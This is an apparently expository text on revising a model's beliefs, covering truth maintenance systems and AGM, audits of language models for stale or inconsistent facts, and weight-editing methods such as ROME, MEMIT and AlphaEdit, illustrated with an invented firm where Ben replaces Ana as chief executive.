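| – | Ana has been replaced | Ana is chief executive |
| Ana is chief executive | – | Ana signs contracts |
| Ana is chief executive | – | Ana may enter the building |
| – | – | Ana is on the board |
| Ana is on the board | – | Ana may enter the building |
| Ben is chief executive | – | Ben signs contracts |
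| Ana is chief executive; Ben is chief executive | – | Contradiction |

Nothing supports "Ana has been replaced", so that node is out and the assumption that Ana is chief executive is in. It follows that she signs contracts. Two separate reasons support the belief that she may enter the building. Nothing supports "Ben is chief executive", so that node and the nodes that depend on it are out.

The system also has to guard against beliefs that support only each other. Suppose the reasoning program infers that Ana is on the firm's list of signatories because she signs contracts, and that she signs contracts because she is on the list. If each belief could support the other, both would stay in after she left the firm. Doyle's system requires every node that is in to have at least one noncircular argument for it, built from valid justifications. The system can keep circular justifications on record,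 but they can't keep a belief in by themselves.

Some sets of justifications allow more than one labelling. If the system assumes that Ana signs unless Ben does, and that Ben signs unless Ana does, it can label either claim in and the other out. Doyle designed the program to choose a labelling close to the current one, but it only approximates the smallest change because finding the exact minimum takes too long. Other sets allow no labelling. A claim whose only justification is that it is out can't stay in or out, and de Kleer warns that such loops can make the program run forever.

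### Ben's appointment, step by step

On 1 March the reasoning program reports that Ben is chief executive, and the system responds as follows:

1. It adds "Ben is chief executive" as a premise. That node goes in, and so does "Ben signs contracts".
2. Both chief executive nodes are now in, so the contradiction node goes in as well. The system doesn't interpret the nodes, so it could detect this conflict only because the reasoning program had already recorded that the two claims are incompatible.
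3. A procedure called dependency-directed backtracking follows the justifications back from the contradiction, looking for an assumption to defeat. Ben's appointment is a premise, so the procedure leaves it alone. Ana's post is an assumption.
4. The procedure doesn't delete the assumption. It adds a justification for the node on the assumption's outlist: "Ben is chief executive" now supports "Ana has been replaced".
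5. "Ana has been replaced" goes in, so the justification for Ana's post is no longer valid. The post has no other justification and goes out.
6. The system rechecks everything that depended on Ana's post. "Ana signs contracts" has no valid justification left, so it goes out. "Ana may enter the building" has lost one justification but still has the one from her board seat, so it stays in. The contradiction goes out.

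This result is correct, unlike the one from making the fewest possible changes. The system drops the belief that Ana has authority to sign because its records show that this belief depended only on her post.

The system also keeps the old justifications. If the report about Ben turns out to be false, the reasoning program removes that premise, and relabelling restores the beliefs that Ana holds the post and has authority to sign, without repeating the inferences. But the labels don't distinguish a claim that was never true from one that has stopped being true. To keep the belief that Ana signed contracts in February, the system needs a separate, dated node with its own justification.

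Backtracking was easy here because there was only one assumption to defeat. If Ben's appointment had also been an assumption, perhaps because it came from a newspaper whose reports the system accepts by default, the procedure could have defeated either one. Where it can, it chooses assumptions that don't depend on other assumptions, but that rule wouldn't decide between these two. Doyle compares this choice to giving up the least entrenched belief in AGM, and the problem of deciding what to rank lowest is much the same.

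Truth maintenance systems do not guarantee consistency, because backtracking defeats only assumptions. If the reasoning program enters two founding years for the firm as premises and marks them as incompatible, the contradiction node goes in and stays in, and so do both years. The name "truth maintenance" suggests such a guarantee, and de Kleer lists keeping the database free of contradictions among these programs' jobs, but Doyle calls this a misrepresentation and prefers the name "reason maintenance".

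### Holding several views at once

Doyle's system keeps only one labelling at a time, so it can't easily compare two incompatible views. De Kleer ran into this limit while writing programs to diagnose faulty electronic circuits, where it is natural to explore several rival explanations together. In his assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), each node carries a list of the sets of assumptions under which it holds, instead of a single in-or-out label.

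De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment, and a set that leads to a contradiction a nogood. If J is the collection of recorded justifications, a node n holds in environment E when n follows logically from E and J. The node's label lists only the smallest consistent environments in which it holds. The label omits larger ones because adding assumptions never removes a conclusion, although it may create a contradiction.

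Take three assumptions about the firm: A (Ana is chief executive), B (Ben is chief executive) and S (Ana has a seat on the board). The firm has only one chief executive, so {A, B} is a nogood.

| Belief | Label |
|---|---|
| Ana signs contracts | {A} |
| Ben signs contracts | {B} |
| Ana may enter the building | {A}, {S} |
| Ben may enter the building | {B} |
| Ana and Ben may both enter the building | {B, S} |

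The program computes the last label by merging each environment in Ana's label for entering the building with each one in Ben's, which gives {A, B} and {B, S}. It then removes any environment that contains a nogood, which eliminates {A, B}, and any that contains a smaller environment in the same label. If the result differs from the old label, the program passes the change on to every node that depends on this one.

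Three assumptions form eight possible environments, counting the empty one. The nogood rules out {A, B} and {A, B, S}, leaving six. The firm in February corresponds to {A, S} and the firm in April to {B, S}. To find out whether Ana signs contracts in April, the program checks whether {B, S} contains an environment from the label for "Ana signs contracts". It doesn't contain {A}, so she doesn't sign them, though she may still enter the building because {B, S} contains {S}. The program can switch between the February and April views without relabelling any beliefs.

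Permanently removing a justification is much harder. The program may have to withdraw a nogood and then restore the environments that nogood had eliminated, which could affect every label. De Kleer advises attaching an extra assumption in advance to any justification that might later need to be removed, then declaring that assumption contradictory to remove it. A developer who expects the firm's building rules to change would therefore need an assumption for each rule.

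### Why the labels can grow so large

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, but the ATMS avoids listing most of them by storing only the smallest. De Kleer considered it practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because contradictions usually involve only a few assumptions and each contradiction rules out many environments at once.

This saving disappears when a belief has many small, overlapping sources of support. Suppose a board of three directors, Ana, Ben and Carla, passes a motion if at least two of them back it, and the assumptions are that each director backs it. The label for "the motion passes" is {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Carla}, {Ben, Carla}. None of these environments contains another, so the program must keep all three. The number rises to 10 with five directors and a majority of three, and to 352,716 with 21 directors and a majority of 11, even though a program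 could count the votes with a few hundred justifications.

*The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) gives a more extreme case, where the system must establish that an odd number of n switches are on. The problem takes only 4n + 1 rules to state, but the answer has 2ⁿ⁻¹ minimal sets of n settings each. For three switches there are four sets, three with one switch on and one with all three on. For 21 switches there are over a million.

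Provan also proves that the number of minimal sets grows exponentially for almost all logical expressions. Nobody can therefore rely on the labels staying short, but the ATMS won't necessarily fail on a typical database, because "almost all" counts every possible expression equally and a firm's rules are hardly a random sample. A system like Doyle's can solve the switch problem in time proportional to n, because it needs only one acceptable answer.

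### Foundations and coherence

Truth maintenance and AGM reflect two views of what makes a belief reasonable. Truth maintenance follows the foundations view, which says an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, and that reason must ultimately rest on beliefs that need no further support. A truth maintenance system therefore stores reasons and computes the beliefs from them. AGM follows the coherence view, which says an agent may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits with the rest, and should change as little as possible when it has to revise its beliefs. AGM revision therefore starts from the whole set of beliefs and replaces it with a consistent set close to it.

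The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that the foundations view doesn't describe people. In experiments, people rarely remembered why they believed something, and they often went on believing it after the original evidence had been discredited. Doyle replies that a program for revising beliefs should be useful and need not share human habits. This seems right for a model that someone relies on to send contracts, because an update should remove beliefs whose evidence no longer holds.

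Harman also thought it reasonable to keep a belief until there is a special reason to give it up. Doyle points out that a truth maintenance system can follow this policy if each belief gets an extra justification that holds unless someone directly challenges the belief. But under that policy Ana would keep signing contracts, since the news about Ben doesn't mention her signature. Storing justifications therefore doesn't protect against under-revision if the justifications are too easy to satisfy.

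Cost was the main complaint of Gärdenfors in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990). He held that tracking the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly" and brings little benefit, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never compared this cost with that of AGM, which needs an entrenchment ranking and must keep the ranking current as well. Doyle's estimates and Provan's give roughly this picture:

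| Method | What it stores | Cost of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's system, with empty outlists | Justifications and one label per belief | At worst, grows with the cube of the number of beliefs |
| Doyle's system, with outlists in use | The same | At worst, exponential in the number of beliefs |
| ATMS | Justifications and a list of environments per belief | Exponential in the number of assumptions in the worst case, but later queries are fast |
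| AGM with a fixed entrenchment ranking | A belief base and a ranking, which can be exponentially larger than the base | At worst, exponential in the size of the base |

These are worst cases, and Doyle concedes that he has no precise figure for how much computation it takes to update a ranking. He argues that if a ranking contains all the information in the justifications, keeping it up to date can't take much less computation than keeping the justifications up to date. That is plausible, and it makes Gärdenfors's complaint look weak, at least for computer programs.

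Gärdenfors also suggested that stored reasons might be unnecessary, because one could recover them from the ranking. He considered a definition on which one belief is a reason for another if an agent who gave up the first would lose the second. This works for Ana's authority to sign, which depends only on her post, but fails for her right to enter the building. She would keep that right if she lost only her post or only her board seat, so by this definition neither is a reason for it. Doyle raises the same problem in general terms and doubts that a better definition would solve it.

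Pollock and Gillies go further in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. They argue that a theory can't work from an agent's beliefs and their logical relations alone, but also needs the arguments behind the beliefs, including arguments that later information can defeat. Abe and Bob are a simple example, since they held the same beliefs about the steel subsidy but rightly revised them differently.

Yet *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, settling a question that Doyle and Gärdenfors had left open. In practice, the choice between them then depends mostly on which information is easier to obtain and keep. Justifications have a clear advantage, because a program can record one whenever it draws a conclusion, whereas someone has to construct a ranking. The two traditions also converged in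 practice, and Almeida and Casals describe truth maintenance as a forerunner of work on belief bases and kernel contraction. Kernel contraction finds every minimal set of beliefs that implies an unwanted claim and removes something from each. For example, to stop believing that Ana may enter the building, an agent has to give up both its belief that she holds her post and its belief that she has a board seat.

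### The yardstick of lost support

Doyle's account gives a simple test for any method of updating a model. After a change, the method must remove every belief that has lost its only support and keep all the others, so under-revision and over-revision both fail. This test is stricter than the AGM postulates, which let an agent drop unrelated beliefs whenever new information contradicts an old belief.

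Applying the test requires knowing what supported each belief beforehand, which depends on how someone recorded it. Suppose a newspaper wrote in January that "Ana signs the firm's contracts", and the reasoning program entered this as a premise. The belief that Ana can sign would then not depend on her being chief executive, so it would survive Ben's appointment. The system would follow its rules correctly but still send the contract to the wrong person. The justification should have made the newspaper's claim conditional on Ana being chief executive.

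A language model may have read both the newspaper's sentence and the general rule about chief executives during training. Its weights contain no explicit list of justifications, so nobody can look up which of the two its belief rests on, or run Doyle's relabelling procedure when one no longer holds. Some memory systems for AI agents now store such a list outside the model. To test the model itself, researchers can supply the supporting facts in the prompt, withdraw one, and check which conclusions change.

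## Finding the beliefs that are out of date or contradict each other

Before changing a model, a developer needs to find out which of its beliefs are out of date or contradict each other. The developer can audit the model by asking it questions and checking its answers against current facts and against each other.

### Asking for the present value

To measure staleness, an auditor needs facts with dates attached. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, gives start and end dates for many jobs, team memberships and company ownerships. In 2022 Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues turned such records into a test called TempLAMA. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and the years between 2010 and 2020 in which it held. For *StaleBench*, a test of retrieval from stored notes, Murshed (2026) started with 5,839 TempLAMA entries and kept the 892 that had a single value in each year and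 changed at least once. An audit should also include facts that haven't changed, so the auditor can later check whether an update damaged anything.

A question that checks whether a belief is out of date must not contain the old value, because that would suggest the answer. For example, the model should be asked "Which team does Peter Sagan currently ride for?" rather than "Does Peter Sagan ride for Bora-Hansgrohe?"

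*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,511 questions written from complete Wikidata histories to separate outdated answers from invented ones. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B coached it until 2023, and C has coached it since. In 2026 an auditor asks a model with a 2022 cutoff who the coach is. If the model answers B, its answer is outdated, but if it names someone who never coached the team, the answer is invented.

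| Answer | Verdict | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| C | Current | The model guessed well, or its training text runs later than expected |
| B | Stale | The model's knowledge was right at its cutoff |
| A | Stale | The model's knowledge was already out of date at its cutoff |
| D, who never coached the team | Wrong | The model made the answer up, or Wikidata's history has a gap |

Llama 2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club before the model's cutoff, so this is a type A answer.

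The answer keys used to check a model's beliefs also go out of date. TempLAMA's "current" values date from 2020, and *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that nobody has systematically updated several popular tests of factual knowledge. An auditor who uses an old key will mark a model's up-to-date answers wrong wherever the facts have changed.

### Old answers from models that know the new ones

The best recent test shows that one question per fact isn't enough. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used the official tables to ask 67 models about the change. They counted a model as having learned of the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. At least 20 models passed,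 including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Phan and Nguyen then asked the same questions without mentioning the reorganisation. Fourteen of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding just "as of" and a recent month brought six of the 20 to 100%. An auditor who asked only the plain question would conclude that most of these models had never learned of the reorganisation. Always mentioning it would hide the outdated answers that ordinary users get.

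Some of the old answers may not reflect outdated beliefs, because a question that names an abolished district could be about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's new name instead, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the ward names that had also existed before the reform.

Where the date appears also matters. When the system prompt stated today's date and step-by-step reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for at least 68% of a set of addresses. An audit should therefore use the same system prompt and reasoning setting as the deployed product.

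Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards whose province had not changed. Adding a date led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to move some of these wards into a neighbouring province. A test containing only changed facts would have missed this over-revision.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for old facts in four small models without post-training. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the former and present holders of a post. In 4% to 10% of the changes for which a model could produce the newer name, it preferred the older name when the prompt gave no date and the newer name when the prompt included one. Editing in the newer fact is the wrong remedy for these cases, because the model already has it.

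### How many facts to ask about

Suppose an auditor draws 400 facts at random from a long list, and the model gives stale answers for 60 of them. The estimated share of stale facts is p = 60/400 = 0.15. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 0.018. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 0.035, so the estimate is 15%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take a sample of 1,600 facts.

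The margin of error applies to the whole list. If only 40 of the 400 facts concern software, and the model is out of date on 6 of them, the rate for software is also 15%, but the margin of error is about 11 points.

The formula also assumes that the facts are independent. The wards in Phan and Nguyen's study weren't, because all the wards of one old province moved to the new province together. Phan and Nguyen estimated that this roughly doubled the variance of their results. The same doubling would widen the margin on 400 facts from 3.5 points to about 5. They also pointed out that finding no errors on 80 wards from 24 provinces is compatible with an error rate of up to 14.2%.

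Checking a sample of a model's beliefs lets developers estimate how many are stale, but doesn't identify the stale ones outside the sample. Checking the answers the model seems least sure of doesn't help much. Elbadry and colleagues tested methods based on uncertainty, correctness and consistency on six models, measuring how often each method ranked a fact that had changed since the model's training cutoff above one that hadn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and these methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93.

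The weights can't contain news from after the cutoff, so the classifier presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change. In a simulation where an auditor could check only 20% of the answers, the classifier found 63% of the stale facts. A baseline found 49% using only how readily such facts change, and it didn't need access to the model's internals. The classifier is useful, but it doesn't replace looking things up.

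### Where a model's knowledge really ends

A model can be out of date even about changes that happened before its published cutoff, so it is unsafe to check only later ones. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Dated Data*. They took versions of the same documents from different months and found which month's version each model predicted best. For many models, this date, which they called the effective cutoff, differed greatly from the published one. They traced the gap to failures in removing duplicate documents and to new collections of web pages that contained a lot of old text.

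Newer measurements show that a model's effective cutoff also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated US economic facts, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events and put the end of the same model's knowledge at October 2023. Different methods may explain part of this gap of more than two years, but exact monthly figures are probably also harder to retain than major news.

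A model's knowledge can also decline in steps as events get more recent. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers on a scale from 0 to 2, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. The model's published cutoff of January 2025 is close to the second drop but doesn't indicate the first.

When a model's published knowledge cutoff is wrong, it is usually later than the model's actual cutoff. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked models which way the market had moved in a given month. Seven models had both a measurable and a published cutoff. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the published one for five of them, the same for one, and a month later for one. GPT-5.5's recall ended in June 2025, six months before its published date. In contrast, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*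 (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of GPT-4o denied knowing about events after October 2023, its stated cutoff, but that its actual knowledge could extend a few months further.

Models can misjudge what they know, so they need to be tested as well as asked. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the economic facts but answered 76% correctly on a subset chosen to exclude easy guesses. Llama 3.3 instead kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had dropped to chance.

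### Comparing the model's answers with each other

You can check a model for contradictions without knowing the correct answers, most simply by asking the same question in different words. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a version of this to test for stale beliefs, asking about 18 recurring facts in three phrasings each. The researchers dated every answer by the years in which it would have been correct, and found that the small OLMo 2 models' answers didn't point to one consistent year.

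An auditor can also ask for facts that follow from other answers. GPT-6 correctly named the successor of all 29 Vietnamese provinces that had merged into a province with a different name, even when the question gave no date. These answers imply that addresses in the old provinces now belong to the successors, but GPT-6 was among the 14 models that rarely gave the new province for an old address.

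One way to measure inconsistency is to compare the probabilities a model gives to a claim and to its negation. The axioms of probability require the two to sum to 1, so a model that gives 0.7 to the claim and 0.6 to its negation is off by 0.3.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied this check to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and to Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For every label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its first word would be "yes" or "no" and from the number it wrote when asked for one.

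| System | Average miss | "Yes" to both, of 480 | "No" to both, of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Random variation between repeated requests would explain a miss of only about 0.013 for Jev, so its inconsistency is real. Jev also did worse when Li and colleagues added up its probabilities for all three labels. The total averaged 1.14 instead of 1.

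Qwen's two rows show that the result depends heavily on how a probability is read, since the model leaned towards "no" by one method and towards "yes" by the other. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that incoherent reports can mean either that the beliefs themselves break the axioms or that the measurement method misreports them. Wording also matters. Replacing "not X" with "Y or Z", which meant the same thing here, changed Jev's answers by 0.060 on average, about as much as its miss on negation.

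Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. The models mostly passed simple negation checks in the same study, but several were inconsistent on this law. For the firm, it says that

P(Ben signs) = P(Ben is chief executive) × P(Ben signs, if he is) + P(Ben is not) × P(Ben signs, if he is not).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to Ben's appointment, 0.9 to his signing the contracts if he has the post and 0.1 if he doesn't, it should assign 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 to his signing them. A direct answer of 0.5 would mean that the model hadn't used the news about Ben to update its belief about the contracts. In Potash's tests, which used invented records supplied in the prompt, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average.

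Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while more of Gemini's gap persisted. Averaging several answers would help with instability but not with lasting contradictions. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers, so a contradiction is a good reason to look a fact up.

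The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence, since stale beliefs can agree with each other perfectly.

### What the questions miss

The 15% figure applies only to the beliefs on the auditor's list, and nobody has a list of everything a model believes. Tests built from Wikidata lean heavily towards politicians, coaches and company heads, because their terms have recorded dates. A firm's building rules or a renamed software command may never appear in such a test. Adding questions from the model's intended area of work helps, but only with changes that somebody has thought of.

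A model may also recall a fact without using it, so correct answers in an audit don't guarantee correct behaviour. Jia found that two models could recall how markets had moved in past months, but that adding the date to a forecasting task for those months had no detectable effect on their forecasts.

Conversely, an outdated belief can affect advice when no one has asked about it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and didn't warn that they might be out of date. To find such beliefs, an auditor has to set tasks whose correct answer depends on the changed fact but that don't mention it.

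## Editing single facts in the model's weights

If an audit shows that a model still names Ana as chief executive, the most direct remedy is knowledge editing, in which a program calculates a small change to some of the model's weights and adds it to them. The best-known methods, published between 2022 and 2025, share some simple algebra, which also explains much of what goes wrong with them.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

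A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part processes each token separately. The last step of the feed-forward part multiplies a vector k by a matrix of weights W and adds the result, v = Wk, to the token's vector.

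In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated this multiplication as a lookup. The key k encodes a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v encodes what the model has learned about it, such as its location in Seattle. They edit a fact by changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested which layers matter for recalling facts by running GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 facts under three conditions. The first was a normal run. The second added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The third kept the noise but restored one vector from the normal run. Restoring the vector for the last token of the name, in the 15th of the model's 48 layers, brought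 back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs around the same token and layer brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. This is why most later methods edit feed-forward weights in the early and middle layers.

### The ROME formula

Meng and colleagues called their method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Let the columns of K be the keys of everything a layer already stores, and let the columns of V be the matching values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, so that W minimises ‖WK − V‖², the total squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

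WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as well as it can, while giving exactly the new value v∗ for the edited subject's key k∗. The problem is therefore to minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗. The usual technique for constrained problems, Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and so

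Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

Substituting Ŵ into the constraint gives an expression for Λ whose numerator is the difference between the desired value and the layer's current value. Nobody can list every key in K, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.

For the invented firm, the program would find k∗ by placing the firm's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the keys at the name's last token. It would then search for a v∗ that makes the model complete "The firm's chief executive is" with "Ben". A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model completes "The firm is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model describes the firm as.

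The formula also shows what happens to other facts. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by the same vector, v∗ − Wk∗, multiplied by

s(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

Suppose keys have only two coordinates and most stored facts use the first, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited fact has the key (1, 1). For a common key, (1, 0), s is 0.01/1.01, so about 1% of the edit also applies to that fact. Without the C⁻¹, it would be 50%. But for a rare key, (0, 1), s is 1/1.01, so 99% of the edit applies. ROME thus reduces the edit's effect on keys in commonly used directions but increases its effect on rarely used keys that resemble the edited one.

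To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that a model initially finds unlikely, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was still more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement, did well on the edited facts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

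ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because the first is stored under the key for the Space Needle and the second under the key for Seattle. Likewise, teaching a model that the firm's chief executive is Ben doesn't necessarily teach it what job Ben has.

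### From one fact to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to batches with a method called MEMIT. Write K₀ and V₀ for the old keys and values, K₁ and V₁ for the new ones, and Δ for the change to W. MEMIT minimises the combined error

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖².

Setting the derivative to zero, and cancelling the terms that the old weights already satisfy, gives

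Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ.

R is the error the old weights make on the new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the edited weights to fit the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). It edits the lowest layer first and recalculates the keys after each step, because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

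After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time and got 26.6% of unrelated questions right, compared with 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it scored 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones, which means the edits had more or less destroyed the model.

MEMIT still lets new facts push old ones aside if that lowers the total error. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed the trade-off by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the weights. They built a matrix P that turns every protected key into zero, so that PK₀ = 0. Any change of the form ΔP then leaves those keys' values untouched, because

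(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀.

In the two-coordinate example, if all the protected keys lie along (1, 0), P deletes the first coordinate. The edit to (1, 1) then works through the second coordinate alone, and the 1% leak drops to zero. The full AlphaEdit formula is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method tries not to disturb, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. Fang and colleagues took the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Real keys point in almost every direction at least slightly, so they treated a direction as free if the sample barely used it.

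AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on CounterFact's edited facts and 94.2% on rewordings of them after 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3. MEMIT scored about 65% on both. But AlphaEdit's score on facts about similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. AlphaEdit protects only the sampled keys, so edits can still change neighbouring facts outside the sample.

### When the model writes its own answer

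The 98.9% score doesn't show that the problem is solved, because CounterFact only compares the probabilities of two answers. Other common tests are lenient in a different way. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that many researchers used teacher forcing, which means they fed the correct answer to the model while testing it. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first word wrong, the tester still supplies "Horacio" and checks whether "Coppola" comes next. The testers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have written afterwards.

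Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and, where a model had answered wrongly, edited in the correct answer. The edited model then wrote until it stopped by itself, and another model judged the result. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% correct on Llama 2, compared with about 96% in the usual style of test. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, but GRACE and WISE, which attach extra components to the model and leave its original weights alone, scored 1.2% and 21.6%.

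Much of the loss came from text that the models added after the right answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another gave "April 1st" and added that it ended at noon on 2 April. In a separate comparison on Llama 3, ROME's score fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when its answers ran to a natural stop instead of being cut off. So the 38.5% partly reflects models that have the new fact but don't end their answers properly. A person could sometimes overlook the extra words, but a program that copies the answer into a contract would include them.

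Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, and their models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, so the exact figure may not apply to newer methods. The lesson about testing still seems sound, because the drop appeared for every method and all three question sets they tried.

### One edit after another

Facts change at different times, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues found that average success fell to about 10% when 1,000 edits were made one at a time. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or lower. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but the fine-tuned models scored only between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE left answers to unrelated questions completely unchanged, but it hardly ever produced the new answers.

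New edits also damage earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 facts to Llama 3, the model initially answered questions about the first batch well, but its accuracy on them fell rapidly as later batches were added. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already reported that both ROME and MEMIT steadily damaged neighbouring facts, although MEMIT caused the model to forget almost three times fewer earlier edits.

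AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits and then tested it with more. The table gives the percentage of edited facts for which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
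| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-J's return to 97.8% is hard to explain if damage accumulates steadily, and Suresh and Hariharan do not settle whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The near-identical scores of all four models at 5,000 edits raise a similar doubt. But other tests do suggest harm at this scale. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its ability to tell requests it should refuse from harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

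Suresh and Hariharan found that the method's success also depends on the model's design. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because those two models arrange or rescale their feed-forward calculations differently. Even where the probability scores matched those in the original paper, the edited models wrote incoherent text. The researchers couldn't determine whether the editing or the published code caused this.

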